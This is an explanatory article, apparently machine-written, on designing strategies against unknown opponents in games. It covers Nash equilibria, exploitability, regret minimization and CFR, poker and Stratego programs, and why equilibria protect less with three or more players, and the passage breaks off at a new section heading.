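# Playing Many Unknown Opponents: Equilibrium Strategies and Adaptation

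## What does it mean to design a strategy for unknown opponents?

A poker player, a bidder in an auction and a trading program all earn amounts that depend on what others do, which they usually don't know in advance. The standard approach in game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, is to compute an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and play one's own part in it. Another approach, opponent modelling, is to estimate the other players' strategies by watching them play, then choose the strategy that earns the most against that estimate. Designers can also combine the two.

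Designing a strategy for unknown opponents means designing an agent that will play several other agents many times. The designer does not know their strategies and wants the highest total payoff against the ones the agent actually meets. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives this as the goal of agents in multi-agent environments generally. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) separates this problem from others that researchers had tended to confuse with it, such as computing an equilibrium or describing how people learn. In that paper's version, the designer also names a class of opponents that the agent should do well against, and convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in itself. Some such class is necessary because in most games no single strategy is best against every opponent.

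### Games, strategies and equilibria

A *game* consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. A *strategy* specifies the probability that a player takes each action in every situation it can face. For one round of rock-paper-scissors, a strategy is three probabilities, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each player.

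A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. If one player chose rock more often than the other actions, the other player would do better with paper, and the first could then gain by switching to scissors. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard with more than two players or when the players' interests are not directly opposed.

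In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to zero, so when there are two players, their interests are directly opposed. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because the players can gain or lose together. In the version in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect.

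In an *imperfect-information game*, players cannot see everything relevant. In poker, the usual example, a player who holds a King and faces a bet cannot tell whether the other player is betting on an Ace or bluffing with a Queen. The situations that a player cannot tell apart when it has to act form an *information set*. A strategy has to choose each action with the same probability in all of them, so the player with the King cannot plan to call the Queen and fold to the Ace.

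In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game many times and remember what happened, so their behaviour in one round can depend on all earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, a well-known rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies the other player's previous move. Albrecht and colleagues note that agents may also choose differently near the end if they know when the game will finish.

Equilibrium agents normally don't use this memory. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) points out that the strongest equilibrium-based poker programs treat each hand as an independent encounter, even though the same players can play hundreds or thousands of hands in a session.

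### What an equilibrium guarantees

With two players and a zero-sum game, there is a good reason for ignoring the history. The minimax theorem establishes that such a game has a *value*, a number *v* with two properties: player 1 has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to *v* at most. In symbols,

*v* = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of *u*₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of *u*₁(σ₁, σ₂),

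where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies and *u*₁ is player 1's expected payoff. The equilibrium strategies are the ones that achieve this. To see why, suppose both players are at an equilibrium and player 2 then switches to something else. Player 2 was already playing a best response, so the switch earns player 2 the same or less. Because the payoffs add up to zero, player 1 earns the same or more.

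This argument requires no knowledge of the opponent, which makes an equilibrium strategy attractive to a designer who has none. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. A seat at a poker table can be worth slightly more or less than 0, but if two players take turns in each seat, the differences cancel and an equilibrium strategy loses to nobody on average. Luck in the cards can still outweigh skill for a long time. The argument assumes a single opponent whose loss is the player's gain, and it fails with three or more players.

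*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins from the strategy beyond the value of the game. For player 1, this is *v* − min over σ₂ of *u*₁(σ₁, σ₂). Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors has exploitability 0. Always playing rock has exploitability 1, since an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. Published figures may be per player or summed over both players. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) notes that OpenSpiel, a software library of games, reports the sum, and halves it to get a figure per player.

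"Exploitability" also has a second use. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes that the term traditionally applies to two-player zero-sum games, then extends it to any number of players as the most that any single player could gain by deviating from a strategy profile. That quantity is better called the *equilibrium gap*. It is 0 exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium, but it does not limit how much a player can lose when the others play other strategies.

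### A lopsided opponent

The drawback of this guarantee is that equilibrium play prepares for an optimal opponent, while real opponents have weaknesses. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) calls equilibrium play "a pessimistic viewpoint" for this reason.

One opponent in Ganzfried's paper on opponent modelling plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Always playing paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, so it earns an average of 0.8 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.7 points a round. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move with equal probability, averages 0 against any opponent, because every move the opponent can make is equally likely to win, lose or draw. Over a hundred rounds, the paper player can therefore expect to earn 70 points more than the equilibrium player. This is an example of *exploitation*, which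 means earning more than an equilibrium strategy would by responding to an opponent's mistakes.

Now let the opponent switch to scissors. The paper player loses 1 a round, the worst result the game allows.

| Own strategy | Payoff against 0.8/0.1/0.1 | Payoff against always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Always paper | +0.7 | −1 | 1 |
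| Always scissors | −0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The danger depends on how often the opponent switches. If the opponent plays scissors outright in a fraction *q* of the rounds and keeps to the old mixture in the rest, paper earns an average of 0.7(1 − *q*) − *q* per round, which stays above 0 until *q* reaches about 0.41. So a model of the opponent can be wrong quite often and still be profitable to use. But an opponent who has noticed the paper player's habit has no reason to keep *q* below that level.

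Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case in that uniform random play gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. In poker, some mistakes lose chips against almost any strategy. For example, a player who folds the best card to a bet gives up a pot they were certain to win. If the bettor was following a two-player equilibrium strategy, they collect that pot without having modelled their opponent.

Shoham and colleagues use the same game to argue that equilibrium players do not win tournaments. Their example is the 2005 championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants and whose winner said he tried to read his opponents' minds. The claim is a little too strong. A uniform player wins half of its decisive games against anyone, so in a knockout of about nine rounds it would win the tournament roughly one time in 500, the same chance as an average entrant. But it has no edge over the *field*, the set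 of opponents that an agent meets, and a large field probably contains someone who does. Shoham and colleagues draw only a limited conclusion from the example. They expect that two players who repeated the game for long enough would tend towards the equilibrium, and they consider equilibria more instructive when the game is simpler and repeated for longer.

### Two small poker games

Most experiments on the question use games small enough for researchers to compute equilibria and best responses exactly. Three-player Kuhn poker has a deck of four cards, from lowest to highest: Jack, Queen, King and Ace. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card. There is one round of betting, with no raises. Until someone bets, each player in turn may *bet* one more chip or *check*, which means staying in without betting. After a bet, each of the other players must *call* by matching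 it or *fold* by giving up the hand. If only one player remains, that player takes the pot. Otherwise, the remaining players show their cards in a *showdown*, and the highest card wins.

*Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) gives a sample hand. The three players hold Queen, King and Ace. Players 1 and 2 check, player 3 bets, player 1 folds and player 2 calls. The pot holds five chips, three from the antes and two from the bet and the call. Player 3 wins it with the Ace for a profit of 3 chips, while player 1 loses 1 and player 2 loses 2.

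The full game has 601 nodes and 48 information sets, 16 for each seat (Ganzfried, 2026, *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*). Each seat has 16 because it can hold any of four cards and may have to act in four betting situations. Every decision is a choice between two actions, so 48 probabilities describe an agent's full strategy across all seats. Even so, the game has infinitely many equilibria, which include bluffing (betting with a weak card) and slow-playing (checking with a strong card to draw out a bet).

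Leduc hold'em, which Southey and colleagues devised, is a two-player game with six cards, two each of Jack, Queen and King. Each player antes one chip and gets a private card. After a betting round with bets of 2 chips, the dealer turns up a public card, and a last round follows with bets of 4. A player whose private card pairs the public card wins; otherwise, the higher private card wins. The game has 936 information sets.

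### What the designer may have to work with

How much of the extra 0.7 a designer can hope to gain depends on the circumstances, and the first one Ganzfried and colleagues consider is past data. The designer may have records of the specific opponents the agent will face, records of a wider population they come from, or no records. An earlier project that the paper describes, by Bard and others, built its counter-strategies from a database of more than 8.4 million poker hands with every private card visible. Ganzfried and colleagues used no records in their own experiments, so their agent had to start with an assumption about how its opponents play and correct it during the match.

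How much an agent sees of its opponents' play also depends on the game. Rock-paper-scissors reveals both actions after every round, while poker reveals cards only at a showdown. In the sample hand above, player 3 learns that player 2 called with a King, but player 1 folded, so player 3 can infer only that player 1 held a Jack or a Queen. The agent has to build its *opponent model*, an estimate of another player's strategy, from these partial observations. The cards it sees are also a biased sample, because players fold weak cards more readily than strong ones.

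A *static* opponent keeps the same strategy throughout, while an *adaptive* one changes its strategy in response to play. Much of the work on modelling assumes static opponents; Southey and colleagues make this assumption but call it unrealistic. When opponents are adaptive, the agent's own play influences theirs. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Down always pays the first player one point more than Up, whatever the second player does. But if the first player always plays Down, the second will settle on Left, and the first will get 2. If the first player always plays Up, the second will settle on Right, and the first will get 3. An action that looks worse in every single round can therefore earn more over many rounds, because it teaches the other player to respond differently.

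The number of rounds limits all of this. Matches in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which used three-player Kuhn poker for several years, ran to 3,000 hands. Each opponent spends a third of those hands in a given seat and holds a given card in a quarter of them, which leaves about 250 hands for each pairing of seat and card, before subtracting the hands that end in a fold. A session of 300 hands leaves only 25. Southey and colleagues took two or three hundred hands as a realistic limit for play against people, and they were studying Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states.

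When there are several opponents, they may coordinate with one another. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) observe that many methods assume the other agents choose their actions independently, which allows a separate model for each. If two opponents follow a joint plan, separate models will not capture it, however many hands the agent observes.

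## How is an equilibrium strategy computed?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can compute an equilibrium exactly if the game is small and approximate one closely if it is large. The same algorithms run on games with three or more players, but most of them are not guaranteed to find an equilibrium there.

### Linear programming

The equilibrium strategies of a two-player zero-sum game are the ones with the highest worst-case payoff. Finding one is a *linear program*, which means maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software can do it. For rock-paper-scissors, the unknowns are the probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* of the three actions and the worst-case payoff *v*. The program maximises *v* subject to

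*p* − *s* ≥ *v*, *s* − *r* ≥ *v*, *r* − *p* ≥ *v*, *r* + *p* + *s* = 1,

with no probability below 0. The left-hand sides of the three inequalities are the payoffs against rock, paper and scissors. Adding them up gives 0 ≥ 3*v*, so *v* cannot exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only when the three probabilities are equal.

Poker is harder because a player can act several times in one hand. The designer could list every complete plan, but the list grows quickly. In three-player Kuhn poker, each seat has 16 information sets with two actions each, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 plans, and each additional information set doubles that number. The designer could instead use the probabilities of single actions as the unknowns, but the payoff would then depend on products of those probabilities, so the program would no longer be linear.

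The *sequence form*, which Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel published in 1994, avoids both problems. Its unknowns are weights on sequences of a player's own actions. Say that player 1 holds a King, checks with probability 0.8 and calls a later bet with probability 0.5. The sequence "check" has weight 0.8 and "check, then call" has weight 0.4. "Check, then fold" also has 0.4, and a linear constraint makes these two add up to the 0.8 before them. Each seat needs only 33 weights, including one for the empty sequence at the start. With two players, the expected payoff is

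*u*₁(*x*, *y*) = Σ *x*ᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ,

where *x* and *y* are the players' weights and *A*ᵢⱼ is the payoff when sequences *i* and *j* meet, multiplied by the probability of the deal. For a fixed *y* this is linear in *x*. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, sets out the resulting pair of linear programs, one for each player. They grow only in proportion to the game tree, but the tree of Texas hold'em is far too large even so.

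### Fictitious play

Iterative methods start from an arbitrary strategy and improve it by repeated play. The oldest is *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In each round, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the other's strategy and plays a best response to it.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both start with rock, and repeat their last action whenever it ties for best. In round 2, each has seen only rock, so both play paper. The records now contain one rock and one paper. Against that mixture, paper earns 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so both play paper again. They play paper three times in all, then scissors six times, then rock nine times, and the runs keep getting longer. Neither player ever settles on uniform play, but their records approach it, and fictitious play outputs the record rather than the latest action.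 After ten rounds, a best response to the record wins 0.3 a round. After 46 rounds, when the record contains 10 rocks, 15 papers and 21 scissors, it wins 0.13.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the records converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In the example, exploitability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds in general. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the conjecture, even for play without ties. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved that no fixed power of *t* gives a rate that holds for all games, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the distance from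 equilibrium shrinks only as *t*^(−1/*k*). In the game for *k* = 5, which has 31 actions per player, cutting the distance to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds. These games were built to be slow, and fictitious play does much better in some of the poker experiments below.

### Regret matching

*Regret* is how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. Averaged over *T* rounds, player *i*'s regret is

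*R*ᵢ = (1/*T*) max over σᵢ of Σₜ [*u*ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢᵗ) − *u*ᵢ(σᵗ)],

where σᵗ is the strategy profile in round *t* and σ₋ᵢᵗ is the part of it that belongs to the other players. *Regret matching*, an algorithm from 2000 by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done than the action played. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring actions whose total is negative. If no total is positive, it plays all actions equally often.

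*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, shown in the first two rows of this table. The third row continues the paper's example.

| Own action | Opponent's action | Regrets this round (rock, paper, scissors) | Totals | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
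| Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the first round, rock lost to paper and scored −1. Paper would have drawn, scoring 1 more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more. The strategy after round 3 happens to be the equilibrium, but the next round will move it away. Neller and Lanctot note that the strategies from individual rounds stay erratic and only their average converges.

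To see why the average approaches an equilibrium, suppose both players use regret matching in a two-player zero-sum game until each has an average regret of at most ε. Let *ū* be player 1's average payoff over those rounds, so player 2's is −*ū*. Any fixed strategy earns the same against player 2's average strategy as it would have earned on average against the strategies player 2 actually used. By the definition of regret, player 1 can therefore get at most *ū* + ε against player 2's average strategy. By the same reasoning for player 2, player 1's average strategy earns at least *ū* − ε against any strategy. If both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, so the averages approach an equilibrium as ε shrinks.

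The argument relies on the game being zero-sum when it sets player 2's payoff to −*ū*, and on there being only two players when it replaces an opponent's changing strategies with their average.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

In a game like poker, there are too many complete plans to run regret matching over them, just as there are for the linear program. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) solved this with *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set.

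Each copy needs a payoff for each action at its information set, and it uses the action's *counterfactual value*. This is the expected payoff from taking the action there, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponents would bring the game to that point if the player tried to reach it. The weight excludes the player's own probability of reaching that point, because otherwise the copy at an information set that the current strategy never reaches would stop learning.

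For example, suppose a player in two-player Kuhn poker, played with a Queen, a King and an Ace, holds the King and faces a bet. The opponent is equally likely to hold the Ace or the Queen, and currently always bets with the Ace and bets half the time with the Queen. The weights are therefore ½ for the Ace and ¼ for the Queen. Calling loses 2 chips to the Ace and wins 2 from the Queen, so its counterfactual value is ½ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = −0.5. Folding loses the 1-chip ante in both cases, so its counterfactual value is (½ + ¼) × (−1) = −0.75. If the player currently calls half the time, the current strategy is worth −0.625. Calling then has a regret of +0.125 and folding has a regret of −0.125, so the player always calls in the next iteration.

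Suppose the opponent, who is learning in the same way, has stopped bluffing. The only hand the opponent can now hold is the Ace, with weight ½. Calling is worth −1 and folding −0.5, and since the player always called, the regrets are 0 for calling and +0.5 for folding. The totals become 0.125 for calling and 0.375 for folding, so the player next calls a quarter of the time. That makes bluffing attractive again. The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, while their averages approach the equilibrium.

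Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets. Pushing each of these down separately is therefore enough. Their bound on the average regret after *T* iterations is

*R*ᵢ ≤ Δ |*I*| √|*A*| / √*T*,

where Δ is the range of payoffs, |*I*| the player's number of information sets and |*A*| the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to 0 after every iteration. Strass (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation*, explains that this lets it react sooner when an action that used to be bad becomes good.

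### Results in two-player poker and Stratego

In 2007, two-player limit Texas hold'em was still too large for CFR, so Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar cards together, which cut the game from about 9 × 10¹⁷ states to 1.65 × 10¹². They ran two billion iterations in just under 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the resulting strategy could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. An opponent in the full game might win more because they can tell the grouped cards apart.

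Larger computers and better variants closed much of that distance. The program Cepheus computed a near-perfect equilibrium strategy for two-player limit hold'em in 2015, according to *SpinGPT* (2025). In the no-limit game, where players can bet any amount, Libratus beat champion players in 2017, partly with very large bets. Top players were not using such bets at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program, approximates an equilibrium with a neural network and recomputes its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands and describes GTO Wizard AI as the strongest program in no-limit hold'em.

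The board game Stratego has far more hidden information than Texas hold'em. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player holds one of 1,326 possible hands. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called DeepNash by *self-play*, or playing against copies of itself. In such games, plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies without settling, as the rock-paper-scissors players did. The researchers therefore penalized DeepNash for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes the learning settle at a fixed point. They then used that fixed point as the next reference and repeated the procedure. In small games, the sequence of fixed points provably converges to an equilibrium. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on a site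 for human players and reached third place.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It also uses a penalty to keep self-play stable, and reduces the penalty and the size of its updates together as training proceeds. During a game, it samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves on each, and adjusts its strategy for the current move. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

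Nobody can compute exploitability in a game this large, because that requires computing a best response, which is also infeasible. The match against Niemeijer is a partial substitute. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned money for every win and draw. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) relies on similar evidence for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Its agent learned by self-play in seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

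### Why three players are harder

With three players, the expected payoff contains products of all three players' weights. If two of the strategies are fixed, a linear program can still find the third player's best response. But computing an equilibrium means solving for all three strategies at once, so the products of unknowns remain.

The difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in the sequence form. Computing an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* for games with three or more players, and even for two-player games that are not zero-sum, as Li and Huang (2026) note in *When Are We Near Nash?*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but offer no obvious shortcut to it. In a typical one, a huge network consists of separate paths, and the task is to start at one end of a path and find another end. Another end must exist, but walking there may take an astronomical number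 of steps. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated into an equilibrium problem, so a fast method for computing equilibria would solve them all quickly. Researchers have found no such method, and most expect that none exists.

The result applies to the worst case as games grow, so a particular game, or even many of the games people care about, may still have fast solutions. It does not affect whether equilibria exist. Being zero-sum does not exempt three-player poker from the result, because any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff brings the total to zero.

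### What self-play reaches instead

With three players, CFR still drives every player's regret towards 0, but low regret implies only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint distribution over play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. The players' choices can depend on one another, as if a shared signal coordinated them, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they choose independently.

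Neller and Lanctot show the difference with a two-player game that is not zero-sum, in which a couple chooses between a film and a football match. Going to the film together gives one of them 2 points and the other 1, going to the match together gives the reverse, and going separately gives nothing. If they toss a coin and both follow it, each averages 1.5. Always choosing the same activity would have earned either of them at most 1 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If each instead chooses independently, still picking each activity half the time, they meet only half the time and average 0.75. Either could then average 1 by always going to their favourite, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium, even though neither player had any regret with the coin toss.

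The equilibrium gap measures this failure. For a strategy profile σ it is

ε(σ) = max over *i* of max over σᵢ′ of [*u*ᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(σ)],

which here comes to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. In a zero-sum game with two players, the payoffs that the averages lose for one player are a gain for the other, and the two cancel in the proof above. Here both players lose.

With three players there is a second problem, because the average strategies may not be an equilibrium even when no player has any regret. Li and Huang give a three-player game in which every regret is 0 and the gap is ½. The following game has the same numbers. Players 2 and 3 each show heads or tails, and player 1 may bet that they differ, winning 2 points if they do and losing 1 if they match. Players 2 and 3 share the other side of the bet, and if player 1 stays out, everyone gets 0. Suppose that throughout training player 1 stays out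 while players 2 and 3 always match, showing heads half the time. Player 1 has no regret, because every bet would have lost. But averaging keeps only how often each player shows heads and loses the fact that they match. If players 2 and 3 follow their average strategies independently, they differ half the time, and a bet earns ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ on average.

Self-play can still end at or near an equilibrium. In a worked example by Strass, two players in a game much like the couple's settle on the same activity within seven rounds, and that outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Results in poker are mixed. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that regret-based methods no longer reached equilibrium reliably in two-player Leduc hold'em after a small rule change made it general-sum (not zero-sum). Li and Huang ran sixteen newer variants of these methods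 on 64 versions of that game, in which tied players get back only part of their bets. At least one variant reached a gap below 10⁻⁵ in 57 of the 64 versions (89%), and the best single variant did so in 80%.

On three-player Leduc, a CFR variant that discounts old regrets and predicts new ones reduced the gap to 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 4 × 10⁻³ for CFR+. No theorem guaranteed this result, but the designer can check it in a game of this size because measuring the gap takes only one best-response computation per player, about as much work as one training iteration.

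### Exact solutions for three players

A designer who wants a guaranteed equilibrium can write down the conditions that define one and search for a solution. Ganzfried's quadratic programming approach starts from each player's best-response problem in the sequence form. Each sequence gets a *slack*, a nonnegative number that measures how far the sequence falls short of the best available. The product of a sequence's weight and its slack must be 0, so a player uses only sequences that are as good as any other. If the weights and slacks meet these conditions for all three players, the weights form a Nash equilibrium.

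The products of unknowns make this search hard. The commercial solver Gurobi uses *branch and bound*, which splits the ranges of the unknowns into smaller pieces, replaces each product with linear limits that hold within a piece, and discards pieces that cannot contain a solution. In 2025, Gurobi solved three-player Kuhn poker in under 2.5 seconds after Ganzfried removed actions that are never needed, such as folding an Ace to a bet. It did not solve the full game within 24 hours.

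The slacks had no upper limit, which left the solver with infinite ranges to split. In *Variable Bound Tightening*, Ganzfried derived limits from the payoffs. A player can win at most 4 chips in a hand and lose at most 2, so no sequence can fall short by more than 6. He found similar limits for another set of unknowns, the multipliers attached to the constraints. All eight versions he tried with limits on one or both sets solved the full four-card game in under 17 seconds, the fastest in 0.642 seconds. The version without limits found nothing in 300 seconds. Tighter limits did not always help. The fastest version limited only the multipliers, and adding the limit of 6 on the slacks raised the time to over 16 seconds.

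In his paper on projected exploitability descent, Ganzfried reports that an earlier version of the method solved the four-card game in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card game in 8 hours. The five-card game has 60 information sets, compared with 48 in the four-card game.

### Descending towards an equilibrium

Projected exploitability descent (PED) is Ganzfried's approximate method for such games. It adjusts the players' strategies step by step to reduce the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone, which is 0 exactly at an equilibrium. This sum changes more smoothly than the equilibrium gap, which depends only on the player with the most to gain, and which player that is can change abruptly from one step to the next.

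Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute a best response for every player with a linear program.
2. Holding those best responses fixed, work out how the sum would change with each weight, and move all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it.
3. Replace the result with the nearest set of weights that forms a valid strategy, since the move usually breaks the constraints of the sequence form.

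On five-card Kuhn poker, 20,000 iterations from uniform strategies reached a gap of 0.0016 chips per hand. A player who deviated perfectly from that profile would gain about 5 chips over a 3,000-hand match. Reducing the gap directly ended at 0.0236 chips per hand, which would be worth about 71 chips over the same number of hands.

Fictitious play and CFR both improved faster than PED at first. In the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then became considerably worse, while fictitious play oscillated and finished with a gap similar to PED's. PED improved slowly but almost continuously, and took less computing time. In the six-card game, both older methods stayed ahead of PED throughout, and fictitious play did best, so PED's steady progress gave it no advantage.

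Ganzfried combined the methods by running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then using PED to refine the best profile it found. The combination did better than each method on its own and brought the gap well below 10⁻⁴. However, the comparison included only the original form of CFR. Li and Huang's results on three-player Leduc, a much larger game, suggest that the newer variants would do better. Ganzfried did not test PED on Leduc because the game's sequence form is too large to store explicitly in memory.

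## Why does an equilibrium protect less with three or more players?

Even a designer who could compute every equilibrium of a three-player game would have to choose one without knowing which equilibrium, if any, the other players had chosen. In a two-player zero-sum game, this choice is harmless. Every equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, so if two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. Game theorists call such strategies *interchangeable*. With three or more players, or with payoffs that do not add up to zero, strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined.

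### Following different equilibria

The couple who chose between a film and a football match were playing a version of the *Battle of the Sexes*. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) gives these payoffs for the game, with the wife's listed first.

| | Husband: opera | Husband: football |
|---|---|---|
| Wife: opera | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
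| Wife: football | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each independently chooses their own favourite with probability 3/5. If the wife follows the first and the husband follows the second, they go out separately and both get 0, the worst payoff in the game.

The third equilibrium, which looks like a compromise, does not protect them either. It pays each of them 1.2 on average. If the husband switches to always choosing football, he still averages 1.2, but the wife drops to 0.8 because she joins him only two fifths of the time. She could guarantee herself 1.2 by choosing the opera with probability 2/5, but that strategy is not part of any equilibrium.

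This game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and receives −5 when the couple meet. The couple still have the same equilibria and the same problem, so three-player zero-sum games are no safer than two-player games with partly shared interests.

The problem also arises when all three players have real choices and identical roles. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a majority vote in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get ½ each and the third player loses 1. "Everyone picks 0" and "everyone picks 1" are both equilibria, so a player who follows one and meets two players who follow the other loses 1 every round.

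Randomising reduces the damage but does not remove it. A player who picks 0 with probability *p* loses *p* on average to two opponents who pick 1, and 1 − *p* to two who pick 0. The best average payoff the player can guarantee is therefore −½, at *p* = ½, even though a fair share of the game is 0. Self-play does not help, because the agent trains only against itself. The agent may settle on 0 or on 1, but it cannot learn from this training which one its eventual opponents will pick.

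Three-player Kuhn poker has a milder version of the problem. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, derived an infinite family of equilibria in which player 2 always loses 1/48 of a chip per hand on average. When they combined strategies from different equilibria in this family, player 2 lost 1/32 of a chip per hand. In this combination, player 2 bluffed a quarter of the time with the Jack and never with the Queen, while player 3 never bluffed with the Jack. A player spends 1,000 hands in that seat during a 3,000-hand match, so the difference comes to about 10 chips.

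Some equilibrium strategies are safer than others. Szafron and colleagues showed that player 2 avoids this extra loss by bluffing equally often with the Jack and the Queen, as long as the other players also choose from the same family of equilibria. A designer can use such a result to choose between equilibria, but it doesn't protect against opponents who play strategies outside that family.

### Correlation that strangers do not share

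Self-play with three or more players can end in a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices depend on one another. The history of play they share during training can act as the signal that coordinates them, but an unknown opponent was not part of that history.

MacQueen and Wright (2023) note in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that even players from the same training run may not be in equilibrium once each follows only its own average strategy. The couple who tossed a coin had this problem when they chose independently instead, and their average payoff fell from 1.5 to 0.75.

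Separate training runs can also produce conflicting conventions. MacQueen and Wright tested this on a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Player 1 sees which of two hands chance has dealt and sends one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 must both respond with the action that matches the hand. Everyone gets 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either hand, so there are two equally good conventions.

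Thirty copies of CFR, trained from different random starting points, each learned one of two conventions. When a player from one group joined players from the other, the signals meant the opposite of what the receivers expected. The payoff fell from 1 to about 0, even though the players had identical interests and the same learning algorithm.

### Two opponents against one

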